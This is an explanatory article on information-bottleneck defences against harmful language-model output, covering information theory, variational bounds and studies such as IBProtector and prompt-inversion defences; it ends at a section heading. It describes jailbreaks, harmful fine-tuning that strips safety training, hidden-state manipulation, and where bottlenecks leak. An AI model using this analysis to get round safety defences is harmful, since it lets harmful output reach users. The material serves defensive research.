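# Information-bottleneck defences against harmful output from language models

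## The problem and the information-bottleneck idea

Information-bottleneck defences aim to keep a language model from producing harmful text by restricting the information that passes through some point in the system. They can limit the information in the prompt before it reaches the model, or in the vectors that the model computes. The name comes from a 1999 proposal in information theory, unrelated to safety, to compress a signal as far as possible while keeping what it reveals about a second quantity. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck*, describe their prompt filter as the first defence of its kind based on this principle.

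### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for a token at a given layer is a hidden state. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, write out what a layer does to the hidden states x. Slightly simplified, it makes two updates:

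x̃ = x + Attention(x)

x′ = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention mixes information between positions. For every token, the model computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point and adds up those tokens' values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. The MLP is a small network that then processes each position separately. The "x +" and "x̃ +" are residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can bypass the layer's computation. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for each further token.

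After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it on example answers and then on judgements about which of two answers is better, rewarding refusals of harmful requests. This training adjusts the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned. Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Transformer* that the resulting safety knowledge is spread across billions of parameters, so there is no single place to read or override the decision to refuse. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) cite evidence in *Representation Noising* that safety training mostly suppresses or bypasses harmful capabilities without removing them.

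### Three threats

An attacker with the least access to a model can only send it text. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. *JBShield* (2025) reports an average attack success rate (the share of attempts judged to have produced harmful output) of 61% across various attacks and models without its defence.

Harmful fine-tuning requires more access, either to the model's weights or to a service that lets customers train the model further. The attacker uses this access to train away the model's safety behaviour. Rosati and colleagues did this to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and scored its answers with a harmfulness classifier. The average score was 0.05 before the attack. At the lowest of three learning rates, it rose to 0.47 after 1,000 harmful examples and 0.74 after 10,000. At the two higher rates, 1,000 examples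 raised it to 0.73 or more. Extra safety training before the attack did not help, and the model's scores afterwards were between 0.74 and 0.76 in every setting.

The remaining threat is direct manipulation of hidden states. A white-box attacker, who can read the model's weights and internal values, runs a copy of the model and alters its hidden states while it generates text, without any training or change to the weights. Teo and colleagues argue that models become more vulnerable to this attack as their hidden states grow wider, which would make the vulnerability a side effect of scale.

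An attacker's access to the model matters for any defence. A filter that cleans the prompt can protect a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers, but it offers no protection against someone who has downloaded the weights, because they can leave the filter out.

### Entropy, mutual information and representations

The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

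A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and two fair coins have 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is also the limit of lossless compression, which *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) describes as one of the two basic quantities of information theory.

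The other is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. Mutual information is zero when A and B are independent. It also equals the KL divergence between the joint distribution of A and B and the distribution they would have if they were independent. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

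A representation Z of an input X is anything computed from X, with or without added randomness. A prompt with some words masked is a representation of the prompt, and so is a hidden state. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call Z sufficient for a target Y when I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), meaning that Z keeps all the information X has about Y. A sufficient Z is minimal when no other sufficient representation has a smaller I(X;Z). Both conditions are needed because a copy, Z = X, is always sufficient (*Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning*, 2019).

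### The objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, started from a gap in the theory of lossy compression. That theory gives the best possible code once someone has specified which errors matter and how much, and in many problems nobody can. Their way out was to name a second variable Y and let it define what is relevant. They minimised I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y) over all ways of computing Z from X. Dividing by β leaves the solution unchanged and, with α = 1/β, gives the form that Liu and colleagues use for prompts:

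minimise αI(X;Z) − I(Z;Y)

The weight α sets the penalty for each bit of information that Z keeps. When the penalty is very large, the best Z is a single point that carries no information, and as the penalty approaches zero, Z can become arbitrarily detailed.

The choice of Y largely determines which information a compressed representation should keep. Tishby and colleagues use recorded speech as an example. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave. It loses no relevant information if Y is the words spoken, but it loses most of it if Y is the speaker's identity.

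A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let X be two independent fair bits and let Y be the first of them.

| Z | I(X;Z), bits kept | I(Z;Y), useful bits | αI(X;Z) − I(Z;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 2 | 1 | 2α − 1 |
| The first bit | 1 | 1 | α − 1 |
| The second bit | 1 | 0 | α |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping both bits is sufficient but wasteful. Keeping only the first is sufficient and minimal, and it gives the lowest value in the last column when α is between 0 and 1. When α is above 1, the penalty for keeping a bit exceeds its benefit, so the best choice is to keep nothing. The second bit takes up as much room as the first but is useless for the task, which shows that narrowing a channel does not by itself ensure that it carries useful information.

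Achille and Soatto would call the second bit a nuisance, meaning something that affects X but is independent of Y. They prove that a sufficient Z can hold at most I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) bits about any nuisance. This limit is 2 − 1 = 1 bit if Z keeps both bits, and zero if it keeps only the first. So compression removes whatever the task does not need, without anyone having to list it.

This is the attraction for defending against jailbreaks, where the wording wrapped around a harmful question might count as a nuisance. Whether it does depends on Y. If Y is the answer that the model ought to give, here a refusal, the bare question is enough to predict it and the wrapping is surplus. If Y were whatever the undefended model actually replies, the wrapping would be among the most informative parts of the prompt and the objective would preserve it. (Even with the right Y the fit is loose, since the presence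 of such wording is itself a sign that a refusal is due.)

### Why a limit at one point limits what follows

The data-processing inequality states that processing cannot create information. If Z is computed from X alone, then I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) for every Y. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied it to a network in which each layer takes its input only from the layer before. For a layer hⱼ, a later layer hᵢ and the network's output Ŷ,

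I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;hⱼ) ≥ I(Y;hᵢ) ≥ I(Y;Ŷ)

Later layers cannot recover information about Y that an earlier layer has lost, so a defender does not need to control the whole network. If everything must pass through one point, and only one bit of information about the prompt gets through, the rest of the model has only that bit to work with.

The condition that everything must pass through the bottleneck is hard to meet. Achille and Soatto caution that layers need not form such a chain in networks with skip (residual) connections, although whole blocks of layers still do. In a language model, narrowing only the MLP branch therefore achieves little, because the residual connection carries the full hidden state past it. Narrowing the complete hidden state of every token between two layers closes this route, but only for information from the prompt. An attacker who alters hidden states in later layers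 adds information that never went through the bottleneck. The model also stores what it learned in training in its weights, so a bottleneck can remove the wording that elicits a dangerous answer without removing the knowledge behind it.

### What the objective leaves open

If we add a harmful answer W to the toy case and let it depend on the same first bit as Y, every Z carries exactly as much information about W as about Y. No Z can therefore keep all the information about Y while hiding W. If Z contains the first bit, with or without the second, it carries all the information about both answers. If Z is only the second bit, or nothing, it carries no information about either. Adding noise does not help, because a copy of the first bit that is right nine times in ten still carries 0.53 bits about each answer.

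The outcome depends on how much Y and W overlap. If W were the second bit, keeping only the first would separate Y from W perfectly. If W required both bits to be 1, keeping only the first would leak 0.31 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty in W. In general, by the data-processing inequality, if Y can be read off Z exactly, Z must carry at least I(Y;W) bits about W, whatever its design. Advice on which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed is an everyday case of near-total overlap, since careful and malicious readers need the same fact.

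Chechik and Tishby addressed this difficulty well before language models. Their paper, *Extracting Relevant Structures with Side Information*, extends the bottleneck to discard information about a second, unwanted variable. In the notation used here, they minimise αI(X;Z) − I(Z;Y⁺) + γI(Z;Y⁻), where Y⁺ is wanted, Y⁻ is unwanted and γ is the weight on discarding information about Y⁻. When they used the method to sort messages from two very similar computer-hardware newsgroups, with messages from science newsgroups as the unwanted material, mean accuracy rose from about 55% to about 63%. They also note that in general the goal can be reached perfectly only in an asymptotic limit.

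The privacy literature has an even closer relative. In *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014) consider someone who shares data with an analyst but wants to keep a correlated fact private. Their privacy funnel minimises the information released about the private fact while requiring a set amount about the data, which they describe as the opposite optimisation to the bottleneck. The analyst is both the legitimate recipient and the possible adversary, much like the user of a chatbot. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) uses the term perfect privacy for a release that reveals something about the data but nothing about the private fact. Such a release does not always exist.

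Makhdoumi and colleagues prove that if the released data carry I nats of information about the private fact, an adversary's average gain from seeing them is at most 2√2·L·√I, where L is the largest possible loss from a wrong guess. The square root makes this a weak guarantee, since a leak of only 0.01 nats still allows a gain of up to 0.28 L.

The objective αI(X;Z) − I(Z;Y) relates to harm only through the choice of X, Z and Y. *JailMeter* (2026), a framework for judging whether a jailbreak has worked, uses the same principle for the opposite purpose. It compresses a model's response to the part that answers the malicious question, which is the part a defence is meant to remove.

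The defences make these choices as follows.

| Defence | What it compresses | Where | What it keeps or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The prompt, by masking tokens | Before the model | Keeps what predicts the expected answer |
| Feng and colleagues | Hidden states, into a short discrete code | Midway through the layers | Keeps a safe-or-unsafe bit and some content for the answer |
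| Teo and colleagues | Hidden states or the queries and keys made from them, into fewer dimensions | Between two layers, or within attention | Keeps refusals and ordinary answers |
| Rosati and colleagues | Hidden states on harmful text, by retraining the weights | Across all layers | Loses what predicts harmful output; a separate training term protects harmless output |

Only the first of these follows the 1999 objective closely. Rosati and colleagues reverse the sign of the second term, so that Y is something to forget. Feng and colleagues let the upper half of the model draw its queries from the uncompressed hidden states, so information can bypass the code. Teo and colleagues limit the number of dimensions, which is different from limiting information. Achille and Soatto observe that a minimal representation need not have few dimensions. Conversely, a single number with enough decimal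 places could in principle encode an entire prompt. Nobody can calculate these mutual informations exactly for real prompts and hidden states, so a defence has to train on a substitute, such as a variational bound, which is a computable quantity provably above or below the true value.

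## How information flow is limited and estimated in a network

Exact solutions to the objective αI(X;Z) − I(Z;Y) exist mainly when X, Y and Z are all discrete or all jointly Gaussian. For harder cases such as images, *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaces both terms with variational bounds that a network can estimate from a batch of examples.

### The two bounds

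The method needs an encoder, a decoder and a prior. The encoder turns an input x into a probability distribution p(z|x), from which the network draws Z. The decoder q(y|z) predicts Y from Z. The prior r(z) is a simple distribution used in place of the overall distribution of Z.

The compression term, I(X;Z), is the average KL divergence between the distribution of Z for one input and its distribution over all inputs:

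I(X;Z) = Eₓ KL[p(z|x) ‖ p(z)]

The difficulty is p(z), which averages the encoder's output over every possible input. Putting the prior in its place gives

Eₓ KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)] = I(X;Z) + KL[p(z) ‖ r(z)] ≥ I(X;Z)

KL divergence is never negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on I(X;Z). It exceeds I(X;Z) by the divergence between the true distribution of Z and the prior. For example, suppose Z copies one fair bit, so that I(X;Z) is 1 bit. A prior that gives each value a probability of 0.5 yields a bound of exactly 1 bit, while a prior that gives one value a probability of 0.9 yields 1.74 bits.

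The prediction term is I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z). The decoder's average loss, −log q(y|z), is the cross-entropy that classifiers and language models already minimise in ordinary training. It is never smaller than H(Y|Z), because a decoder cannot do better on average than the true probabilities allow. Hence

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − E[−log q(y|z)]

H(Y) does not depend on the network, so training can ignore it. What remains is a loss that a network can compute:

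loss = E[−log q(y|z)] + α Eₓ KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)]

Lowering this loss lowers an upper bound on the original objective. To guarantee that little information gets through, a defender needs an upper bound on that information, because a lower bound can fall while the true value stays the same.

Training adjusts each weight using its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Drawing z at random in the middle of the network would block the gradient calculation. Alemi and colleagues therefore write z = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε, where the encoder computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ, and ε is standard normal noise. The randomness now comes from ε, which does not depend on the weights, and z varies smoothly with μ and σ, so the gradient can be calculated.

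The method reduced the error rate on a standard set of handwritten digits from 1.38% to 1.13%, with a bottleneck of 256 numbers and α = 0.001. The paper also reported more robustness to deliberately altered images. Results were best when the compression term was between roughly 10 and 100 bits. Errors rose sharply once α passed about 0.01, because the bottleneck then let through fewer than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, too few to tell ten digits apart.

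Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, applied the method inside a transformer, the architecture that language models use. This transformer classifies images, which it cuts into patches and processes much as a language model processes tokens. Murphy placed a noisy bottleneck on the output of each of its 36 attention heads, which move information between patches. Accuracy was 69.2% with no attention and 78.2% in the unmodified model. Allowing about one nat of information for every ten patches raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points, and allowing about one nat per patch raised it by roughly 2 more.

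Murphy kept the residual connections. They do not bypass the limit on information passing between patches, because they carry only each patch's own content, and attention is the only route from one patch to another. The same design in a language model would limit what each position receives from the others, but a token's own identity could still reach the last layer through the residual connections.

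### What a noisy number or a bit costs

For one number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a standard normal prior, the KL term is

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The KL divergence between a Gaussian with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 0.5 and a standard normal prior is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) ≈ 0.82 nats. When the numbers have independent noise and independent priors, their KL divergences add up.

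| Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Cost in nats | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.31 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 6.64 |

An encoder that always outputs the prior incurs no penalty and transmits no information. The penalty grows with precision. Each halving of an already small σ adds about one bit, and a number without noise has an infinite penalty. Without the μ² term, an encoder could make its signal so large that the noise no longer mattered.

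The order of the two distributions matters too. Bai, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a variational bottleneck between an image encoder and a language model to make the model describe fewer objects that are not in the picture (*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow*). Their loss puts the encoder distribution first, as the bound requires, but their closed-form expression puts the prior first. For the worked values above, that expression would give 2.81 nats, which would not be a bound on I(X;Z).

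Bai and colleagues also add noise only during training. At test time they pass on the mean μ without noise, so the KL term no longer limits how much information gets through. This may be harmless when the aim is better captions, but a defence against an attacker would have to add noise at test time too.

A mask or a discrete code consists of bits. If a bit is 1 with probability p, and the prior probability is r, the cost is

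KL = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

For p = 0.9 and r = 0.5, this is 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits. At the same r, the value is zero when p = 0.5 and reaches ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, or one bit, when the choice is certain.

In a mask, r is the fraction of tokens the designer expects to keep. If r is 0.1, keeping a token with probability 0.9 adds 1.76 nats to the term. A keep-or-drop decision can carry at most one bit, or 0.69 nats, so in this case the term penalises keeping tokens but measures information poorly. It also covers only the decision to keep or drop a token, and a kept token passes through whole.

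### Training through a hard choice

A network that passes information as bits is harder to train than one that passes noisy numbers. Suppose a network computes a probability p and outputs b = 1 if p is above 0.5 and b = 0 otherwise. A small change in p almost always leaves b unchanged, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to update the weights that produce p.

The straight-through estimator avoids this problem by passing the hard bit b to the rest of the network on the forward pass, but treating b as if it were p on the backward pass, which computes the gradients. A small rise in p then counts as an equal rise in b.

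This makes training possible, but the gradient is for a function the network does not compute, and it can push training in the wrong direction. For example, the loss (b − 0.4)² is 0.16 at b = 0 and 0.36 at b = 1, so the bit should settle at 0. But the slope at b = 0 is −0.8, so training raises p until the bit flips. At b = 1 the slope is +1.2, so training lowers p until the bit flips back, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Setting b to 1 at random with probability p does not fix this, because the average slope is zero at p = 0.4, where the bit is still wrong 40% of the time.

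The limit on information is exact because the rest of the network receives only whole bits during both training and use, regardless of the quality of the gradients that produced them.

### Noise, codes and width

A designer can restrict a signal by adding noise, replacing it with a discrete code or giving it fewer dimensions. These methods differ greatly in capacity, which is the most information that can get through.

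Adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each of d numbers, with an average signal power of P per number, limits their capacity to (d/2) log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits. For example, four numbers with equal signal and noise power can carry at most 2 bits. This limit applies to a single pass. Averaging 12 noisy copies of the same signal, as Alemi and colleagues did in some of their evaluations, would raise it to 7.4 bits.

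A discrete code can carry at most log₂ N bits, where N is the number of possible codes. One token from a vocabulary of 32,000 therefore carries at most log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits.

Reducing the number of dimensions is by far the loosest restriction. A hidden state of 2,048 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold 32,768 bits, enough in principle to encode about 2,190 tokens. Halving the number of dimensions still leaves 16,384 bits. These are upper limits, and a trained network may use far less. But a defence that only reduces dimensions depends on how training leads the network to use the remaining capacity.

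Teng (2026), in *GRIP*, tested noise and low dimension separately and together. The GRIP system answers questions using retrieved documents. The language model receives the full question, but a short extract from the documents has to pass through four noisy numbers. Teng wanted this channel to carry what the documents add rather than repeat the question, so the paper estimates how many bits about the question the channel contains. The results below are for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents.

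| Channel for the extract | Estimated bits about the question | Claims without support in the documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 numbers with noise | 0.47 | 8.6% | 76.5% |
| 4 numbers without noise | 2.38 | 13.2% | 74.0% |
| 4,096 numbers with noise | 10.85 | 24.7% | 72.1% |
| No bottleneck | 14.20 | 24.3% | 71.2% |

Neither adding noise nor using fewer numbers was enough by itself, and the capacity formula suggests why. With as much noise as signal, 4,096 numbers can still carry 2,048 bits, and four numbers without noise are limited only by their numerical precision. Using fewer numbers did not always give better results, either. Two noisy numbers reduced the estimated information to 0.31 bits but also reduced accuracy to 74.2%, while sixteen let through an estimated 4.73 bits and gave 72.8% accuracy.

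Teng describes the estimator as a loose upper bound and relies only on comparisons between settings. The tests used one language model, Llama-3-8B, and nobody tried to defeat the channel. Each extract also enters the model's context as ordinary text after the step that uses it, so the bottleneck does not control everything the model receives from the documents.

Accuracy fell by 23 to 33 points across five datasets when Teng removed the question's direct route to the model. Teng concludes that four noisy numbers alone are too few to support text generation. But the channel takes in the extract and not the question, so some of that loss would probably occur however wide the channel was.

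### Whether trained networks compress

A network without noise or discrete codes may lose no information. The tanh function, common in older networks, squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 but never maps two numbers to the same value. With almost any choice of weights, a layer that uses tanh gives different outputs for different inputs. This holds even when the outputs are close together, because squeezing can be reversed, just as multiplying by 1,000 undoes dividing by 1,000.

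Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) show in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that, in a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions, the mutual information I(X;Z) between the input X and a layer's output Z is infinite at every layer if X is continuous. If X is discrete, I(X;Z) equals the input's entropy H(X) at every layer for all but a vanishingly small set of weights. Training cannot change either value. This holds even if later layers have fewer neurons, because arbitrarily small differences in a layer's output can still distinguish inputs.

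That is hard to reconcile with a well-known claim about how networks learn. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that during training, layers first fit the data and then, in a longer phase, compress the input. Saxe and colleagues disputed this in 2018. According to *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the compression phase disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero.

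Goldfeld and colleagues traced the disagreement to the measurements. Both groups had divided each neuron's output into bins and calculated the mutual information between the input and the bins. In the original experiment, with 4,096 equally likely inputs, the true value is ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3 nats throughout training, and the estimates approach it as the bins shrink. The estimates that fell during training were measuring clustering, as inputs of the same class moved closer together until they shared a bin.

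Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to the neurons themselves to make mutual information meaningful. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) stresses that in earlier work the noise or bins were only part of the measurement. A network for handwritten digits made about 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and 2,200 with 0.5, so a little noise barely affected its accuracy. Mutual information fell during training in some of the noisy networks, and it always tracked the degree of clustering. Goldfeld and colleagues also present evidence that compression may not be what makes a network generalise to new data.

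The quantity is still hard to estimate because the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For one small network, the researchers' own guarantee required 4 billion samples, but they used 4 million after checking that the estimate was stable. The method is far from practical for hidden states with thousands of dimensions.

*Adaptive Estimators* argues that compression does appear with better estimators. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoided estimation by studying quantised networks, whose neurons can take only a limited set of values, so information can be calculated exactly. Only the output layer and the last hidden layer compressed in tanh networks, and only the output layer did in ReLU networks. Larger networks lost no information even at low precision.

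The exact results deserve the most weight, and they suggest that compression depends on the details of small networks. A defender cannot count on ordinary training to remove any information from a large network's hidden states. Clustering cannot replace that removal, because it hides differences only from someone who reads the values coarsely, and a white-box attacker can read them at full precision.

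### Removing information or hiding it from one reader

Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, tested this on language models. In their setting, a small device runs the first four layers of a model and sends the hidden states to a server, which runs the rest and may try to reconstruct the prompt. This attacker knows all the weights, including those of the defence. The test concerns privacy rather than harmful output, but it shows directly whether a module between layers removes information.

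Layer depth gave little protection. When Llama-2-7B processed medical text with no defence, the attacker recovered 84.7% of tokens from layer 4, 80.7% from layer 8, 80.2% from layer 12 and 81.1% from layer 16.

One possible defence is a residual adapter, a small trained module that adds a correction δ(h) to the hidden state h while the original weights stay fixed. Noorbakhsh and colleagues prove that this often achieves nothing. Write φ(h) = h + δ(h) for the result and x for the prompt. If φ is injective, meaning that it never sends two hidden states to the same place, then

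I(φ(h);x) = I(h;x)

The proof applies the data-processing inequality twice. The adapter computes φ(h) from h, so φ(h) cannot contain more information about x than h does. Because φ is injective, one can also recover h from φ(h), so h cannot contain more than φ(h) does. The two must therefore contain the same amount of information about x.

Adding a correction to a hidden state preserves its information if the corrections for any two hidden states differ by at most L times the distance between those states, with L below 1, because different states then remain different after correction. For example, if the hidden state is a single number h, the correction −0.9h removes nine tenths of its value, but an attacker can restore it by multiplying the result by ten.

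Noorbakhsh and colleagues describe the theorem's limits. The correction −h sets every hidden state to zero, which erases all information, and random noise can also remove information. They state that residual adapters used in practice satisfy L < 1, but they report no measurement of L for a trained adapter.

An experiment by Noorbakhsh and colleagues fits the theorem. They trained residual adapters against an adversary, a second network trained alongside the adapter to recover the prompt. By the end, the adversary recovered only about 50% of tokens, but an attacker trained from scratch on the finished adapter's output recovered over 85%. The adapter had learned to defeat that adversary without removing the information from its output. The paper gives these two figures without a table and doesn't name the model or dataset, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

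Their own adapters have no residual connection. Each one reduces the hidden state from 4,096 numbers to a width r of 256, 512 or 1,024, expands it again and passes on the result in place of the original. Training alternates three updates of the adversary with one update of the adapters. The adapters' loss gives weight λ to making the adversary fail and 1 − λ to predicting the next token. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B with r = 256 and λ = 0.5. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better.

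| Text | Tokens recovered, no defence | Training adversary | Fresh attacker | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reviews | 92.4% | 50.8% | 63.4% | 33.7 → 90.1 |
| Medical | 88.7% | 51.0% | 53.7% | 25.9 → 60.1 |
| Legal | 96.7% | 51.2% | 53.8% | 7.8 → 11.9 |

The first column of results is for the fresh attacker. This adapter does much better than the residual one, but it considerably increases perplexity on two of the three datasets. A gap between the two attackers sometimes remains. On medical text with λ = 0.9, the training adversary recovered 12.5% of tokens and the fresh attacker 34.8%. When Noorbakhsh and colleagues compare their method with other defences, they label 50.8%, 51.0% and 51.2% as results against a fresh attacker, although they attribute these figures to the training adversary in their main results. All the results come from single runs on sequences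 of at most 32 tokens.

The paper credits the narrow width for the protection, but its data support this only in part. On airline reviews with λ = 0.5, the fresh attacker recovered 63.4% at a width of 256, 62.5% at 512 and 58.7% at 1,024, so the widest adapter leaked least. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.9 at a width of 256 reduced recovery far more, from 91.5% to 38.9%. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the hidden states vary most, is a cleaner test of width. In that comparison, keeping 256 directions reduced recovery only to 87.2%, from 88.4% with no defence.

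At 16 bits each, 256 numbers can hold 4,096 bits, while the token they should conceal contains at most 15. Noorbakhsh and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability of recovering a whole prompt, which is roughly the information that gets through divided by the information in the prompt. With these values the limit is about 274, which places no restriction on the probability because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

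Another problem is that the training signal, the adversary's loss, gives a lower bound on the leaked information, although Noorbakhsh and colleagues present it as an upper bound. Their derivation drops a KL term that is never negative, which leaves the same lower bound that Alemi and colleagues use for I(Z;Y). Lowering this bound shows only that one adversary has failed, so the fresh attacker is better evidence, though a stronger attacker might recover more.

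Noise can guarantee that information is removed, but here it also harmed the model's performance. On airline reviews, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 left 76.4% of tokens recoverable, at a perplexity of 46. Increasing the standard deviation to 0.5 reduced recovery to 17.2% but raised perplexity to 2,537, which makes the model useless.

Noorbakhsh and colleagues report that a bottleneck loses names, numbers and technical terms before common words, since rare words take more bits to identify. Their exact figures are hard to reconcile, because recovery at what appears to be the same setting is lower for all tokens together than for either the common or the rare group. Teng describes a similar failure, in which the four-number channel replaces a rare name with a more common one that resembles it. In a safety defence, the rare word might be the one that makes a request dangerous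 or the one that prompts the model to refuse.

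## Masking the prompt before the model reads it

Removing information inside a network is difficult. One alternative is to remove it from the prompt before the model reads it. IBProtector, which Liu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, replaces parts of the prompt with full stops and passes the result to the model. It compresses the prompt rather than the hidden states.

Prompt masking is still the standard example of an information-bottleneck defence. Its training loss comes from the 1999 information-bottleneck objective, with the prompt as X, the masked prompt as Z and the expected answer as Y. Everything the model receives from the user passes through the mask, a condition that many modules placed between layers fail to meet.

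### From prompt to masked prompt

IBProtector consists of a small extractor, which training adjusts, and the target model, whose weights stay fixed. The extractor combines TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, with a one-layer network that outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each token. A prompt goes through four steps:

1. The extractor reads the prompt from left to right and gives each token t a score πₜ, using only that token and the ones before it.
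2. A random draw sets Mₜ to 1 with probability πₜ and to 0 otherwise. These bits form the mask.
3. Tokens with a 1 stay, and a full stop replaces every token with a 0.
4. The target model answers the masked prompt.

In symbols, the replacement is

X̃ = M ⊙ X + (1 − M) ⊙ μ

where μ is the full stop and ⊙ multiplies position by position.

During training, gradients flow from the target model's answer back to the masked positions, and the straight-through estimator lets them pass through the random sampling step. IBProtector replaces tokens instead of deleting them because a deleted token would leave no position for a gradient to reach. Training therefore needs access to the target model's gradients, and both models must split text into the same tokens.

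In one harmless example, a trivia question lists the ingredients of a fried cornmeal food and asks for its name. The mask removes several words and parts of words, but the model still gives the right answer, hush puppies. In another example, an attacker asks Vicuna, an open chat model, to teach people how to manipulate stock prices. The mask removes only the word "how" from the request and parts of a string that the attacker added. Vicuna complies with the original prompt but refuses the masked one.

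### The training loss

Without the constant H(Y), the plain objective is to minimise αI(X;X̃) + H(Y|X̃). Liu and colleagues replace it with three terms:

loss = informativeness + α(compactness + λ · continuity)

By default, α = 0.5 and λ = 1. The informativeness term has two parts:

informativeness = −Σ ln p(Yₜ | X̃, Y<ₜ) + Σ KL[f(X̃, Y<ₜ) ‖ f(X, Y<ₜ)]

The first part is the cross-entropy on the expected answer Y, which is low when the masked prompt makes that answer likely. In the second part, f is the target model's probability distribution for the next token, given a prompt and the expected answer so far. The second part is low when the masked and original prompts lead to similar predictions.

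The KL term is meant to prevent a problem called signalling. The extractor reads the whole prompt, so it could learn to recognise an attack and produce any pattern of full stops that triggers a refusal, whether or not the remaining words made sense. Cross-entropy alone would reward this. Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that training on cross-entropy alone makes a model worse at ordinary questions.

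For harmless prompts, the two parts of the informativeness loss mostly agree. For attacks they conflict, because the original prompt makes the model comply and the KL part penalises moving away from that behaviour. Suppose the model can only refuse or comply, and an attack has reduced the probability of refusal to 5%. The loss is then 3.00 nats if masking changes nothing and 2.70 if masking raises the probability of refusal to 95%. It is lowest, at 1.47, when masking raises that probability to about 40%, at which point a model that always picks the likelier option would still comply. The conflict probably matters most at the start of an answer, since a model that has begun to refuse tends to continue. Liu and colleagues do not test the loss without the KL part.

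The continuity term discourages masks that chop the prompt into fragments:

continuity = (1/T) Σ |πₜ₊₁ − πₜ|

T is the number of tokens. Four tokens with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 give a value of 0.2, while alternating scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.6. The term is an average and stays below 1, whereas the compactness term is a sum that can reach 69 nats for a prompt of 100 tokens. This difference in scale may explain why changing λ had little effect on the results.

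### What the compactness term rewards

A direct penalty on I(X;X̃) can favour stop words such as "the" and "of". These words are easy to predict and so carry little information, which makes them cheap to keep. Liu and colleagues therefore penalise the mask instead of the words, using the KL divergence between each token's score and a fixed prior r:

compactness = Σ KL[πₜ ‖ r]

The effect depends heavily on r.

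| Prior r | Cost of always keeping a token | Cost of always dropping it | Score with zero cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 nats | 0.11 nats | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 nats | 2.30 nats | 0.9 |

At the default, r = 0.5, the term is equally large whether a token is certain to be kept or certain to be dropped, and it is smallest when the chance of keeping the token is 0.5. If a token has no effect on the expected answer, its score should therefore drift towards 0.5, and it will still reach the model about half the time. This may be why parts of the attacker's string survived in the stock-price example.

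The term also does not limit how much of the prompt gets through. If every score is 0.5, the term is zero, yet half the tokens reach the model unchanged. Liu and colleagues miss this because their derivation treats the masked prompt as if it depended on the original only through the mask.

### Refusals as labels

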